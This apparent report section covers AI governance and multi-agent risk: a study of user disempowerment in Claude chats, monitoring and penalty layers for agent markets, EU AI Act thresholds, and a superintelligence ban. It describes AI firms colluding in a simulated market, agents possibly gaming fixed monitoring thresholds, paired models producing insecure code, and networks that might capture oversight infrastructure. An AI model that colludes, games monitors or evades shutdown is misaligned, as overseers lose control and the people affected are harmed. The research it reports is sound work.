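*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how individuals rely on AI. It used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

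Some of these users let Claude make decisions that most people would consider personal. They asked it what to write to a romantic partner, sent the message with few or no changes, and came back for the next one, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Even a low rate can affect many people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. If each had one conversation a week and one in 1,000 conversations were severe, that would be 800,000 severe cases a week, though the true rate for ChatGPT could be quite different.

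Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. Different users may have started giving feedback, or people may have come to trust AI more. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports Davidson's scenario in which customers prefer AI that does not serve their long-term interests, and suggests training AI to please users could make the problem worse.

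The study is much weaker evidence about humanity's control over its future. Most of its results concern what a conversation could lead to, because the researchers could rarely see what users did afterwards. It covers one company's consumer product, and several of the researchers work for that company. Most importantly, it does not count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless people need that skill to understand the world or act on their values. It would not count an accountant who got accurate help from Claude every day as disempowered, even if every accountant in the country did the same and nobody learned the job any more.

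Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major business decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and its role in writing laws. It would also help to test how long hospitals, banks and ministries could keep working with their AI switched off, because people's ability to change course depends more on that than on how often they use AI.

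## What safeguards built for one system miss in a population

Developers usually train and test one model at a time. This suits the classic argument, in which the danger lies inside a single system. A population of AI systems can also do harm through how its members interact, which developers may miss if they examine each member separately. A broader test, such as switching off a hospital's AI for a day, would test the whole hospital.

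### Harm that arises between models

In 2024, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt combined two language models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* reports that each model alone produced insecure software in fewer than 3% of cases, but together they did so in 43%. The experiment examined deliberate misuse, so people supplied the harmful aim, but separate safety tests of the two models would still have missed the danger.

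Programs can also cause harm together without anyone intending it. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, a single sell order set off a chain reaction among automated trading programs that briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, even though none of the programs malfunctioned.

Developers can test a model for a tendency to collude, but Nugteren points out that such tests cannot detect patterns that exist only when models interact. A developer also cannot test its agent with every other agent it might meet, and an agent with memory may change its behaviour as it deals with others.

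Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, use the term "agentic alignment drift" for agents that behave well alone but settle into harmful behaviour together. To rule this out by testing, a developer would have to check every pair of agents, and *N* agents form

N(N − 1) / 2

pairs. That is 4,950 pairs for 100 agents and about 50 million for 10,000. The formula overstates the work if most agents are copies, since 10,000 copies of three models form only six kinds of pair. But it understates the work if a harmful pattern appears only in larger groups, as some of the shared biases in the naming games did.

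### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues propose governing the interactions themselves. Agents would trade services in a controlled market with four layers of safeguards.

The first layer is the design of the market. For example, its operators could separate it from the open internet, banks and power stations, and require a person to approve any action with important effects outside. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "leakage problem": agents are valuable because they can affect the real world, but every channel that allows this could also let harm out. People may also be unable to keep up with the approval requests. If 10,000 agents each made one request an hour, day and night, and each took two minutes to review, the work would require 1,000 people working eight hours a day.

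Each agent would also have to meet minimum safety standards, such as a reliable way for authorised people to stop it. In a group, stopping one agent may not stop its work, because it may have passed parts of the task to others. Overseers would have to track every part. Safety checks can make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may prefer agents without them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but they acknowledge that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance.

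Monitoring would look for problems that the other safeguards had missed. For example, software could alert people if a cluster of agents suddenly became much better at solving problems while gathering resources. Existing methods for finding such clusters come from research on human social networks and would need changes to deal with agents, which people or other agents can delete, restart and copy. Agents also interact too fast for people to follow, so other AI systems would have to do much of the monitoring, and those systems might have the same blind spots as the agents.

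The last layer is regulation. A court could hold a group of agents liable as a single body, as it can with a company, but investigators would still have to work out which agents were responsible. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which state-of-the-art AI identified the agent that caused a failure only 53.5% of the time, and the exact step 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the records and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain.

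Four layers provide strong protection only if they tend to fail for different reasons. Several measures depend on shared infrastructure, such as a central register of agents and their owners. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the AI network itself, might capture this infrastructure and disable the safeguards. Many of the measures still need development.

Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think a population may be easier to govern than a single mind, because people can record and regulate the messages and payments that agents exchange, while a mind's reasoning is hidden. This advantage depends on people understanding the messages, but Nugteren warns that agents increasingly communicate in learned representations that people cannot read.

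### Rules with penalties

Pierucci and colleagues build on this proposal by focusing on incentives. They would keep a public set of rules outside the agents, listing what is forbidden and the penalties for doing it. An agent that keeps breaking the rules moves from "active" to "warning", "fined" and "suspended", and can return to "active" by behaving well. One program looks for violations in public records, and another applies the penalties. Pierucci and colleagues argue that people would have to verify the rules only once, however many agents joined, and then track only each agent's status.

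The plan does not require agents to have good goals, as long as breaking the rules does not pay. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, express this condition as

p × S ≥ G,

where *G* is what an agent gains by colluding, *p* is the chance that this leads to a penalty, and *S* is the expected cost of the penalty. For example, if colluding brings in an extra $200 and leads to a penalty a quarter of the time, the penalty has to cost at least $800.

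Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated market where two AI-run firms sold the same two goods over many rounds. Each firm decided how much of each good to produce, and prices fell as total production rose. The firms could collude by dividing the market, so that each dominated one good and faced little competition. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). They ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and monitoring and penalties.

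| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference. When both firms used GPT-5 Mini, the average score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Penalties lowered the score for all six combinations of models. Using different models did not prevent collusion. Without rules, the three mixed pairs averaged 3.22, compared with 2.98 for the three pairs that used the same model. Using different models may do little on its own to prevent collusion when agents have the same incentive, although Drexler also recommended giving them opposing goals.

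The results probably overstate how well the penalties worked. The monitoring program looked for concentration and specialisation, which the collusion score also measures, so the agents may have learned to avoid whatever triggered a fine. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines may explain part of that. The agents also kept breaking the rules, and received 427 fines over the 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds and that a market with two firms is very simple.

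The approach also works only while the institution is stronger than the agents. A fine can outweigh the profit from rigging a market, but it would not deter agents that expected to take over the world and never pay it. Penalties therefore seem more useful against everyday harms, including some that could add up to gradual disempowerment, than against a takeover.

### The EU category of models with systemic risk

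The EU AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (European Commission, text as of 27 July 2026), a model belongs to this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

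These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. The amendments didn't change the timetable for these duties, but the National Law Review explains that they postponed many rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, to December 2027 or August 2028.

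A network of expert systems could fall outside the category because the Act classifies each model separately. Suppose a company trains ten general-purpose models with 5 × 10²⁴ operations each and connects them. Training all ten took five times the threshold, but the presumption applies to none of them. A specialist like AlphaFold would probably not count either, since under the European Commission's *Article 3* a general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks.

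The European Commission could still place some of the ten models in the category. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, which describes the Commission's thinking about agents as preliminary, says that autonomy and tool use can also be decisive. Even then, the category would cover individual models and not the network.

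Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. As the best models improve, a level of ability that once met this definition may stop meeting it, even though a large population with that ability would be no less dangerous. The fixed threshold partly compensates for this, but if algorithms keep improving by a factor of about 3 a year, then two years later a developer could match a model at the threshold with a ninth of the computation. The Commission can change the threshold in response. The technology industry group CCIA wants it to be higher, according to Euronews (2025). Raising it would leave more models outside the presumption.

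Other parts of the EU rules do consider interactions. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), developers of models with systemic risk should consider the software that others may build around their models. Nugteren notes that the chapter also lists collusion among the tendencies they should evaluate. Draft guidelines from May 2026 treat components that together influence a high-risk decision as a single system. This could cover one bank's team of lending agents, but Nugteren points out that it would not cover harm that arises between agents under separate control.

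*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agent systems cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Once those requirements apply, strict enforcement could therefore keep such systems out of the most sensitive uses.

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk report accidents to the AI Office, while developers of high-risk systems report them to national authorities, so there may be no single authority that sees how the systems interacted. Outsiders might notice the pattern of interaction first, but the draft reporting guidelines gave them no structured way to report it, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*.

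### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, proposes a much stricter measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. An introductory paragraph describes superintelligence as something that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the call itself does not define it.

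A specialist AI system would not meet this description by itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presents AI tools as a beneficial alternative to superintelligence, which suggests that the organisers did not want to ban specialists. But the description is about performance, so a network of specialists that together outperformed people at essentially everything could meet it.

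A ban on such a network would be hard to enforce. If a patchwork AGI formed gradually from different companies' agents, none of the companies would have set out to build a superintelligence, and there might be no clear moment to stop them. A network could also be dangerous without meeting the description, if it was superhuman only at the skills that bring power. Legislators turning the statement into law would have to decide whether to measure each system or the whole network, as they would with Aguirre's test of autonomy, generality and intelligence.

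| Population | EU category of models with systemic risk | Prohibition on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies of one frontier model | Covers the underlying model | Applies if the model, or perhaps the copies together, meets the description |
| General-purpose models below the threshold, connected by one company | Covers a model only if it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it | Could apply to the network as a whole |
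| Narrow specialists from many companies | Probably covers none of them | Could apply to the network, but it is unclear who would have to stop |

### Protecting the population through a few models

These gaps may matter less while most widely used agents run on a few companies' models. Training GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 94 times the compute threshold in the EU AI Act, so the Act's presumption of systemic risk applies to the model behind every copy.

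The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* says the safety chapter is relevant only to a "small number of providers of the most advanced models". This makes inspection practical, since regulators can inspect a few companies more easily than millions of agents. A developer that corrects a fault in its model can also correct it in every copy it runs. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* points out that agents are built on general-purpose models, so the law can act on the model as well as on its uses. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* favours clearer guidance for developers of models with systemic risk, because their duties already apply. Even Tomašev and colleagues, who worry most about networks, say that every agent in a network must be aligned.

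This argument is strong when the danger comes from the model itself. If a frontier model has a misaligned goal or gives people the means to make weapons, fixing the model protects everyone who deals with its copies. The argument is weaker when the danger comes from incentives. The agents in the market experiment were instructed to pursue profit and colluded while doing so, and telling them not to collude barely helped. Frontier developers also can't control other companies' models or copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

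Regulators with limited time should probably still start with the frontier models, because a fault in one of them affects the most agents. They could also require developers to test these models in groups. A company can run thousands of copies of its own model together before release, which would reveal some harmful interactions. Finding harmful interactions between different companies' agents would require the companies to test them together.
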